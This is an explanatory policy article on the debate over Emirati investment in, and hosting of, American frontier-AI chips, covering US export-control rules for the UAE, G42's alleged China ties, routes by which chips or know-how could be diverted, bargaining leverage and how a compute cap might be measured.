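# The debate over Gulf capital and frontier AI: security, leverage and diversion risk

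## How Emirati money and American chips became linked

The most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, take enormous amounts of processing power, or compute, to train and run. Most of this compute comes from specialised chips designed by American companies and installed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Since 2023 Americans have argued over how closely to tie this industry to the United Arab Emirates, which has cheap energy and money to invest, and wants the chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has warned that technology sent to the Emirates may end up in China. Supporters of the partnership want to build data centres there under American conditions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a leaked 2025 memo for accepting Gulf money but against building large data centres in the Gulf.

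### The parties

On the Emirati side, a few closely connected organisations do most of the business. G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion, owns part of G42, as do Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Mubadala and G42 are the founding partners of MGX, a state-backed company that invests in AI, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) lists Mubadala's chief executive as MGX's vice chair. G42, which wants to buy chips, and MGX, which buys stakes in AI companies, therefore have overlapping owners and officers. AFP (2026) reported that the country's sovereign funds manage more than $2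 trillion.

The most important American office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and decides which chips may go to whom.

American AI companies need capital and electricity. At full capacity, the campus planned for Abu Dhabi could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Emirati leaders want an economy that depends less on oil, and they are relying on American suppliers for their AI plans. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," the Emirati ambassador to Washington said in The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

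### Shares, hosting and ownership

Talk of "Gulf AI deals" often runs together three arrangements that give the Emirati side quite different things.

Gulf investors can buy shares in an AI company. The company gets cash, and the investor gets a claim on future profits and any votes, board seats or access to information the contract includes. The purchase does not by itself send chips abroad or hand over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. Gulf investors already hold shares in Anthropic, and in November 2026 funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

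In a hosting deal, an Emirati company supplies the land, electricity and building, and an American company operates the data centre inside. The host earns income, and local users get fast AI services. The machines are on Emirati soil, but the American operator decides who may use them and for what. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating to host Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Semafor reported that none had yet signed and that Google and Microsoft were furthest along.

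Owning the chips gives the Emirati side much more control than owning shares in OpenAI or being the landlord of a data center. A chip owner chooses, within the limits of US law, which models to train and which customers to serve. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of American policy, describes the top chips as ones that could let firms such as G42 train their own frontier models.

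One site can combine these arrangements. Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, involves both Emirati and American companies. It is a G42 project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners, and G42's chief executive has said that the first deliveries of G42's own chips will go into it.

### How a chip licence works

Hosting and ownership both bring chips into the country, so both fall under export control. An export licence is US government permission to send a controlled item to a given recipient. A seller who needs one applies to BIS and states what the item is, who will ultimately receive it and who will use it. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as site security or regular reporting. The requirement also covers transfers within the destination country, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi cannot lawfully pass licensed chips to another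 local firm without checking whether that firm needs permission too.

A licence exception lets exporters who meet published conditions ship a class of goods without applying each time. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, stresses that the item, the destination, the use and every user must all fit the exception.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries, including the Emirates, because officials feared that Chinese organisations would get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The wider licence requirement dates from November 17, 2023, and still covers subsidiaries anywhere in the world of companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo,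 including China, according to the trade-law note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai would therefore need a licence even if Washington exempted the Emirates.

In May 2025, just before President Trump visited the Gulf, the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden-era scheme that had sorted countries into tiers of chip access. That removed one obstacle, but the 2023 requirement stayed, so every sale to the Emirates still needed approval.

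### The accord of May 2025 and the first authorised chips

During that visit the two governments announced a technology partnership and a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on ten square miles, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, and run it with American companies on nuclear, solar and gas power. American cloud companies could offer fast service from there to the nearly half of the world's population living within about 2,000 miles. The compute would go to these "hyperscalers" and to "approved cloud service providers", a category that looks wide enough to include G42's own cloud business. The two governments would work together to check customers' identities.

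In exchange for American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. BIS later described the investment promise as one of "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The Emirates have also made a much larger pledge to invest $1.4 trillion across the American economy.

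The best-known number in the accord is one of the least firm. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Emirates might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year through 2027, with about a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025), relaying that report, identified the chips as H100s, an older model. TNW describes them as Nvidia's latest chips, which would mean far more computing power for the same count.

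Deliveries came slowly. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, processors from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was to monitor. According to Just Security, the department reportedly acted only after pressing the Emirates to fulfil their investment pledges.

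Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. That is half of the 200 megawatts that Stargate UAE's builders plan to switch on first, and a fiftieth of the full 5-gigawatt campus, which would need about 1.75 million chips at the same ratio. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year for itself, which matches its reported one-fifth share of the 500,000.

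The first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips reached the Emirates on May 8, 2026, nearly six months after the authorisation. By then the Iran war had begun, and the campus plan was changing with it. Sources told Reuters in September that the first phase would go ahead with added protection, while the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

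### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a list of names, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Short accounts of the text tend to misstate its structure in one direction or the other.

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and applies the chip licence requirement to some of them. The Emirates had been in one of these, Group D:4, which concerns missile technology. BIS moved the country to Group A:5, alongside close American allies. The move alone would have ended the general licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates. It then exempted shipments in which the final recipient and all end users are approved entities, which it names in a new supplement to its regulations.

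The approved entities also differ in whether they may use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that covers many other sensitive goods, including some military items.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | Leaves out state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
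| G42 and Core42, a G42 company that sells cloud computing | Yes | No | Approval ends on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| MGX | No | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications |
| Other companies | No | No | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

Anthropic is not one of the eight companies on the list, and American companies outside the eight must ask for approval like anyone else. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS names no role for the Pentagon in that decision, although Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials had doubted that G42 would fully separate from China.

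Sellers to MGX still need a licence for each transaction, though they can expect a favourable review. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a news report from the day of the announcement, reports that only one sentence in 17 pages concerns the company. That sentence covers semiconductors and servers bound for the Emirates and, as Morgan Lewis notes, appears in BIS's explanatory preamble, not in the regulation.

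Morgan Lewis's lawyers write that the rule "does not generally ease" chip exports to the UAE, while Just Security's analysts see "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. Both descriptions fit the text, but the second better describes its effect. Little has changed for ordinary Emirati companies, but the buyers behind the large projects can now import chips with no numerical cap. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status. Critics dispute the administration's motives for granting it.

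Some restrictions remain for everyone on the list. BIS states that approval does not override part 744 of its regulations, which restricts exports by end use and end user. Part 744 also contains the Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American items without a licence. An exporter still breaks the law by making a shipment that it knows will, or is highly likely to, lead to a violation. But approval removes the need for an individual licence, and with it the conditions that BIS could attach. According to Just Security, the lost conditions include limits on remote access, which is the use of chips over a network by someone who never holds them.

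The rule may also make it easier to buy shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, requires a filing for some deals involving sensitive technology. Morgan Lewis's lawyers point out that investors eligible for STA can skip this filing. For now the exemption seems to help only the Emirati government, since G42 and Core42 do not have STA.

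### What G42 has to do by April 2027

BIS expects G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, or to apply for renewed approval. BIS has not defined the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about this but had made no final decision. The options included an American majority shareholder and a new company set up in the United States.

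The note in the rule that sets the expiry date makes no exception for a company that has become American, so G42's approval would still end unless BIS gave notice. Even Amazon and Microsoft can receive chips without a licence only because BIS has named them, and BIS can amend its list. This weakens TNW's argument that American ownership is attractive because it is "the only structure that does not need renewing".

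Congress may also step in. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still treated the July easing as current policy on November 18, but by then lawmakers were pressing to attach several chip-control bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. Supporters included Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, called for the defence bill to include chip export controls.

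## The concern that technology will reach China

Moolenaar's committee was worried about G42 well before the May 2025 accord. Its chairmen signed three letters on the subject between January 2024 and June 2025, first proposing a blacklist and later proposing conditions.

### From a blacklist to conditions

On January 3, 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. Ten of the 13 have a Chinese city in their names. Mike Gallagher, then the committee's chairman, wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. Much of his case concerned G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Citing documents the committee had reviewed, Gallagher linked Xiao to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies developing technology with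 civilian and military uses. He also named two of G42's Chinese partners, the telecommunications company Huawei and the genomics company BGI, which already had subsidiaries on the Entity List.

Gallagher argued that American hardware and software were at "significant risk for diversion" because American technology companies did business with G42, which also did business with blacklisted Chinese companies. He feared that Huawei could use G42's cloud services and that research partnerships could transfer controlled knowledge to China. He did not claim that G42 had passed any particular American chip to China.

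The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), overstates Gallagher's letter when it says that a Chinese scientist with links to G42 "stole" American military-funded research. Gallagher did not accuse the scientist of theft in the letter. He wrote that the scientist had done Pentagon-funded work at a Californian university while belonging to a Chinese programme whose members must acquire technology for the state.

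The Biden administration chose to bargain with G42, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. That July, Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wanted the National Intelligence Council to assess G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, military and government, and to see the results before G42 received any technology, services or research. They did not ask Sullivan to stop the deal. They called for rules on sharing chips and model weights, and asked for the assessment to cover research and engineering advances as well as hardware. They also wrote, without giving a source, that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked organisations, some of which were working to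 evade American sanctions.

By June 27, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) was applauding. Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Trump's accord with the Emirates could strengthen American dominance in technology if it came with guardrails, and he made eight recommendations:

1. Use access to American AI to win investment in the United States and to replace China in supply chains.
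2. Require city- or state-level location reporting for advanced chips.
3. Let no large American cloud company put more than 49% of its advanced compute overseas, and let no single country without a US defence treaty host more than 10% of the world's compute for training frontier models.
4. Set limits in total computing power, since a fixed number of chips buys more power every year.
5. Keep Chinese chips and equipment out of these data centres, and bar Chinese organisations and nationals from physical or remote access.
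6. Require strict cyber, physical and personnel security.
7. Train all frontier models in the United States and keep their weights under American control.
8. Make partners choose sides, by refusing Chinese military bases, matching American export controls and restricting investment in China.

G42 comes up once in the letter, as the former owner of a China-focused fund. Politics may explain part of the change, since Gallagher and Moolenaar are both Republicans, and the first two letters went to Biden officials and the last to a Trump official. But Moolenaar's concern had also broadened to partners becoming "independent centers of frontier AI development", which would worry him even if no chips reached China.

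### The routes and their safeguards

Technology could get from an Emirati data centre to China in several ways, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing about the others.

| Route | Main safeguards | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ships chips onward | Licence conditions, inspections, location verification | False paperwork, staged inspections |
| A Chinese company uses the chips remotely | Customer checks | Hidden owners, use below the legal threshold |
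| Someone copies model weights | Site and network security | Insiders with legitimate access |
| People or software carry know-how | Staff screening, limits on research ties and investment | Knowledge that American law does not cover |

A licence ties chips to a named buyer and place, and BIS can send an inspector to check. According to the Federal Register notice of the July 2026 rule, BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates who works with the local authorities. But inspectors can be fooled. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes an American indictment of three people at the server maker Super Micro over servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector while the real machines went to China.

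Location verification should make this harder. In one version, a chip exchanges timed messages with servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make a location check of some kind compulsory. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips going to any foreign country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). As drafted, the requirement would cover G42's chips even though G42 no longer needs a licence.

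The department could choose a much weaker mechanism than timed messages, such as "periodic" audits or statements from the companies. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that a periodic audit need not be a surprise, so a cheating owner could prepare for it. The Super Micro allegations suggest this is a real weakness.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

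The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and that China objected. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Leaders expected to release the text within days, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

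Even perfect location verification would show only where a chip is. A Chinese company could train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi without moving any of them, so the operator has to find out who its customers are and who owns those customers.

BIS addressed Chinese companies' access to chips abroad twice in 2026. In May, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still applied. In a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), Moolenaar praised the administration for closing a "loophole", although the guidance only restated an existing rule. That rule covered Chinese companies acquiring chips but did not stop them from renting someone else's.

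A rule that took effect on November 19 covers the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Sellers anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers later, and centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

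The new control restores part of the licensing requirement that the Emirates' approved entities escaped in July. BIS put it in part 744 of its regulations, which an entity's approval does not override. A seller therefore needs a licence again if it knows that G42 will rent chips to Chinese companies on this scale. But the rule depends on the seller's knowledge, so a customer with hidden Chinese owners could still rent the chips if neither the seller nor the operator looked hard enough. Smaller rentals remain outside the rule.

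A thief could copy model weights without moving a chip or opening a customer account. To offer a model from Abu Dhabi, an operator has to load its weights onto machines there, which exposes them to theft. Moolenaar's security measures, which include tamper-evident cameras and personnel checks, would help. His demand that weights stay "physically and legally" under American control is less clear. Read strictly, it would stop American companies from running their best models in the Emirates at all, but a looser reading would allow it in data centres that Americans operate.

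The administration, however, formally deleted the export-control category for model weights in the November rule. That category was part of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

Know-how is the hardest of these to control, because it spreads through engineers, joint research and software. Governments can screen staff and restrict partnerships, and Moolenaar's proposed limits on investment would remove one channel of contact. But American export law mainly covers American technology, and may not cover what Emirati engineers developed themselves.

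### What has leaked

There appears to be no publicly proven case of AI chips reaching China through the Emirates. The known smuggling cases involve Southeast Asia. Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) describes prosecutions of eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty, over a trade that relied on shell companies, forged paperwork and Southeast Asian ports. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five prosecutions and also reports transit points in the region. One business owner faces charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

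Washington has treated the Gulf and South-east Asia very differently. Four months after easing chip sales to the Emirates, BIS required licences for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing diversion risks, but exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. Nvidia then told server makers to stop shipping to the four Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The halt may last only while the companies work out how to comply. The concern in South-east Asia covers rented chips as well as smuggled ones, because Chinese companies train their models in data centres in Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

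The prosecutions somewhat support this difference in treatment, but the Emirates' clean record is short. The first shipment under the new partnership arrived only in May 2026, and smuggling cases can take a long time to reach court. Smuggling prosecutions also would not reveal much about remote access or stolen know-how.

The most serious allegation against G42 concerns know-how. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China's military used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed that the technology would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target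 American ones in a war over Taiwan.

The allegation rests on anonymous sources describing intelligence that nobody outside government can check. The Financial Times found it unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the Emirates may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the Emirates, but it too called G42's involvement unconfirmed. G42 had already issued a general denial in January 2024, rejecting claims about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex", as AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024) reported.

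If the account is true, it is strong evidence that G42 once passed sensitive technology to a Chinese company, but much weaker evidence about American chips. Location verification and customer checks would not have stopped a transfer of software. The Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy advanced chips less than four weeks after the report appeared. Officials with access to the intelligence may have considered it weak or out of date, or they may have thought the partnership worth the risk.

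Reports of a Chinese military presence in the Emirates are also hard to verify. Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* cites two former senior American officials who said that, around 2020, American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese troops were at Zayed Military City in Abu Dhabi. The agencies had begun to look more closely after the Emirates barred American officials from part of the base. Neither source would explain how the agencies reached their conclusion or what the troops were doing there. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that China was building a port for military use near Abu Dhabi, and soon afterwards that the Emirates had halted the work at Washington's request. Leaked documents indicated that construction had resumed about a year later.

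This evidence affects how far Washington can rely on Emirati cooperation, because inspectors can check only the places they are allowed to enter. It does not show that any data centre leaks technology to China. Some of the military relationship between the UAE and China is public. In 2024 their air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China.

### G42's break with China

In its 2024 statement, G42 described its past Chinese partnerships as normal for a global technology company. It said its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. The missile allegation could therefore concern conduct from just before the change. But the separation cannot have been complete in 2022, because G42 still had Chinese investments and Huawei equipment to give up.

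G42 first sold its stake in Chinese companies, a move Gallagher welcomed in February 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. FDD reports that the Biden administration obtained concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment, before it let Microsoft invest. G42 says it operates within "strict compliance and ethical boundaries", and TNW reports that it has let the US government monitor its data centres. Outside monitoring is better evidence than the company's own assurances, though it covers only the monitored sites.

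Moolenaar wrote in his June 2025 letter that Lunate, a fund manager with links to the Emirati state, was now running G42's former China-focused fund. It is unclear how many of the investments G42 sold to outsiders and how many went to Lunate with the fund. If Moolenaar is right, G42 gave up its Chinese investments, but some of them stayed with another Abu Dhabi institution.

G42 seems to have separated from China in important ways, but the Emirates as a whole have not. The remaining ties matter more for know-how and Emirati incentives than for smuggling, since holding shares in a Chinese company does not move chips to China. A state-linked investor in Chinese AI companies gains when they do well, and has reasons to stay in touch with the people who run them. Moolenaar therefore wanted restrictions on investment in China's AI and chip industries to apply to every Emirati sovereign fund and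 private investor. The Emirates promised in the 2025 accord to cut their AI ties with China, but it is unclear whether that promise covers the fund that Lunate took over.

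## The case for building AI data centres in the Emirates, and who would control them

Supporters of the partnership agree with the Select Committee that Emirati companies have long worked with Chinese ones, but they see this as a reason for the partnership rather than against it. They argue that if American companies supply the chips and run the data centres, Chinese companies will not, and Washington will have bargaining power.

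### Keeping Chinese companies out

The Biden administration made this case first. Microsoft said it had consulted the American and Emirati governments closely before it announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that two months later Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with an American supplier. Chhabra said Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States has a strong military or economic presence. American officials allege that Huawei's equipment exposes its customers to Chinese spying, which Huawei denies.

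The Trump administration extended the argument from Huawei's equipment to AI chips, claiming that China would sell them to the Middle East if the United States did not. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the May 2025 accord, gives production figures that make this hard to believe in the short term. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's AI chips, reportedly produced about 200,000 in 2024, and analysts expected about 400,000 in 2025. The Emirates alone were supposed to get 500,000 American chips a year. Chinese companies also wanted more chips than SMIC could make, which left few to export. Huawei's first announced deployment outside China, in Malaysia, used 3,000 chips.

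Huawei's chips were also slower. Research cited by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the better of Huawei's two chips, the 910C, runs AI models at about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, and Chinese production has probably grown since.

China is a much stronger competitor in cloud services than in chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that TAMM, an Emirati government platform, runs on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Chhabra's argument about infrastructure is therefore stronger than the later one about chips. Without American chips, the Emirates could have rented more Chinese cloud services in 2025, but could hardly have found enough other chips to fill a 5-gigawatt campus.

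### What the United States gets in return

American companies were to receive about four fifths of the chips under the accord, so supporters could say that Americans would run most of the compute. The Emirates also promised matching investments, which addresses the worry that data centres in the Gulf would replace data centres in the United States. CSET says the partnerships open export markets and could let Washington build security and accountability requirements into the region's AI systems. It also warns that the projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned" without sustained American leverage.

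Lawfare proposed that Washington demand more in return for chips. Continued access would depend on Gulf limits on investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, and on Gulf governments replacing Chinese cloud providers in important areas. Gulf money could also pay for American cloud infrastructure in poorer countries, as in Microsoft and G42's joint project in Kenya.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased the controls in July 2026 for mostly military and commercial reasons. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American war against Iran) and its commitment to preventing diversion. In the rule, BIS added that the Emirates are America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. The rule also lifted restrictions on Americans' support for Emirati missile projects,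 as Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Access to chips was thus part of a larger reward for a wartime partner, which helps explain why BIS asked for so little on AI.

It is unclear how much of the promised matching investment the Emirates have made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that they had "reaffirmed" the promise, which is weaker than saying they had kept it, and there appears to be no public tally. In the Federal Register notice, BIS values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, but does not explain the figure or say how much went into AI. Some money has certainly arrived, since MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But those investments bought shares in AI companies, not data centres, and MGX is also backing a data centre near Paris with the French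 developer Mistral. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in 2026 and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

### Who has leverage, and when

The idea that chips give Washington leverage over the Emirates comes from compute governance, the attempt to steer AI by controlling who gets compute. Unlike software or ideas, the chips that train frontier models are physical objects that officials can count. Only a few companies can design and make the best ones. American export law covers these companies' products even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, so a buyer with no comparable alternative has to accept Washington's conditions to get them.

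The claim that China is ready to step in is hard to reconcile with the view that it can supply few chips now. The less China can supply, the more bargaining power Washington has and the less reason it has to hurry. Supporters can hold both views if they think China cannot compete now but soon will, which is roughly CSET's position. That would be a reason to make deals early, but also to settle the conditions before the chips are exported.

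Once the chips are delivered, the host country gains leverage of its own, because they sit in a building that depends on Emirati electricity and falls under Emirati law. Gulf governments that became dissatisfied could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers, or even try to seize the chips, according to a 2025 Just Security analysis.

| Stage | Washington's leverage over the Emirates | The Emirates' leverage over Washington |
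|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Can refuse or delay chips, or attach conditions | Can withhold investment |
| After delivery | Can stop further shipments | Can obstruct inspectors or, in the extreme, seize chips |
| When chips need replacing | Can refuse to supply newer ones | Can buy elsewhere, if a rival has caught up |

Newer chips do more computation for the same electricity, so a company that wants to train frontier models has to keep buying them. If Washington cut off G42's supply, the company could still use its existing chips for years, but it would fall behind the leading developers. The threat of a cutoff may therefore discourage a gradual shift towards China, but it would do little to stop a sudden misuse of chips already in Abu Dhabi.

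American operators would help, because they could refuse customers and decide which model weights to load. Some commentators have also proposed "data embassies", in which American law would govern the data stored in a Gulf data centre. That would settle which courts have jurisdiction over the data, but Emirati authorities would still control the land around the data centre.

The July 2026 rule weakened Washington's bargaining position because approved entities can now keep buying chips unless BIS intervenes. Under individual licensing, a sale could not go ahead until officials approved it, and each application gave them a chance to ask for something in return. Just Security concludes that the administration "handed away" control over compute. This slightly overstates the loss, since BIS can still amend its list, and G42 must become an American company by April 2027 or apply to renew its approval.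 Until then, though, G42 can buy as many chips as suppliers will sell it.

The Emirates also depend on a private supplier, Nvidia, which lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Hancock quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who expects the company to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks.

### Safety and a second centre of compute

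One argument for keeping the United States ahead of China in AI is safety. A developer with a large lead can delay a model to test it or fix a fault, while one whose rival is a few weeks behind has a strong reason to hurry. If Gulf electricity and money lengthen the American lead, they could give American developers more time for safeguards, though the developers would still have to choose to use it that way.

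Whether data centres in the Emirates lengthen the American lead depends on who uses them. An OpenAI model trained in Abu Dhabi would add to that lead, but a frontier model trained by G42 would create another competitor, and another government would have to agree to any slowdown. The planned scale makes a G42 frontier model a real possibility. An unnamed administration official quoted in Just Security's 2025 analysis said the G42 deal could put the world's most powerful training facility in the Emirates by 2029.

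For now, G42 seems unlikely to become a frontier rival. Just Security's 2026 analysis describes it as having less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies, and notes that most new Gulf deals are for applying existing AI. It cites an estimate that only about 15% of AI specialists in the Emirates studied there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. The Emirates therefore depend on foreigners, who can leave.

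Building in the Gulf could also slow construction in the United States. American companies that can get power quickly in Abu Dhabi have less reason to press for faster permits and more electricity at home, as Just Security argued in 2025. The Emirates' promise of matching investments would offset this only if they keep it.

### What a cap on chips would measure

A future rule could restore a limit on Emirati compute, and its effect would depend heavily on the unit used to set it. The table holds the number of chips fixed at the 500,000 a year reported in 2025 and uses Nvidia's published peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

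| Chip (year announced) | Operations per second, one chip | Operations per second, 500,000 chips | Compared with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.3 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| B200 (2024) | about 2,250 trillion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.3 |

The same cap on chip numbers allows about seven times as much compute with B200s as with A100s. That comparison uses peak speeds, and real speeds are lower, but the newer chip is clearly faster. Part of the increase comes from joining two large pieces of silicon in each B200, which Nvidia sells as one chip. A limit on electricity would loosen more slowly as chips improve. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so replacing H100s with B200s gives about 1.6 times as much compute from the same power supply.

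Chips also accumulate. If the Emirates bought 500,000 H100s one year and 500,000 B200s the next, they would have the equivalent of about 1.64 million H100s.

Moolenaar's proposed 10% limit would instead apply to each country's share of the world's computing power for training frontier models, so the same purchases could be legal or illegal depending on how fast other countries built. If, for illustration, the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s for such training, the first year's purchase would put the Emirates at 5%, assuming they used all of it for that purpose. After the second year, their share would be 8.2% if the world total had doubled to 20 million, but 10.9% if it had reached only 15 million.

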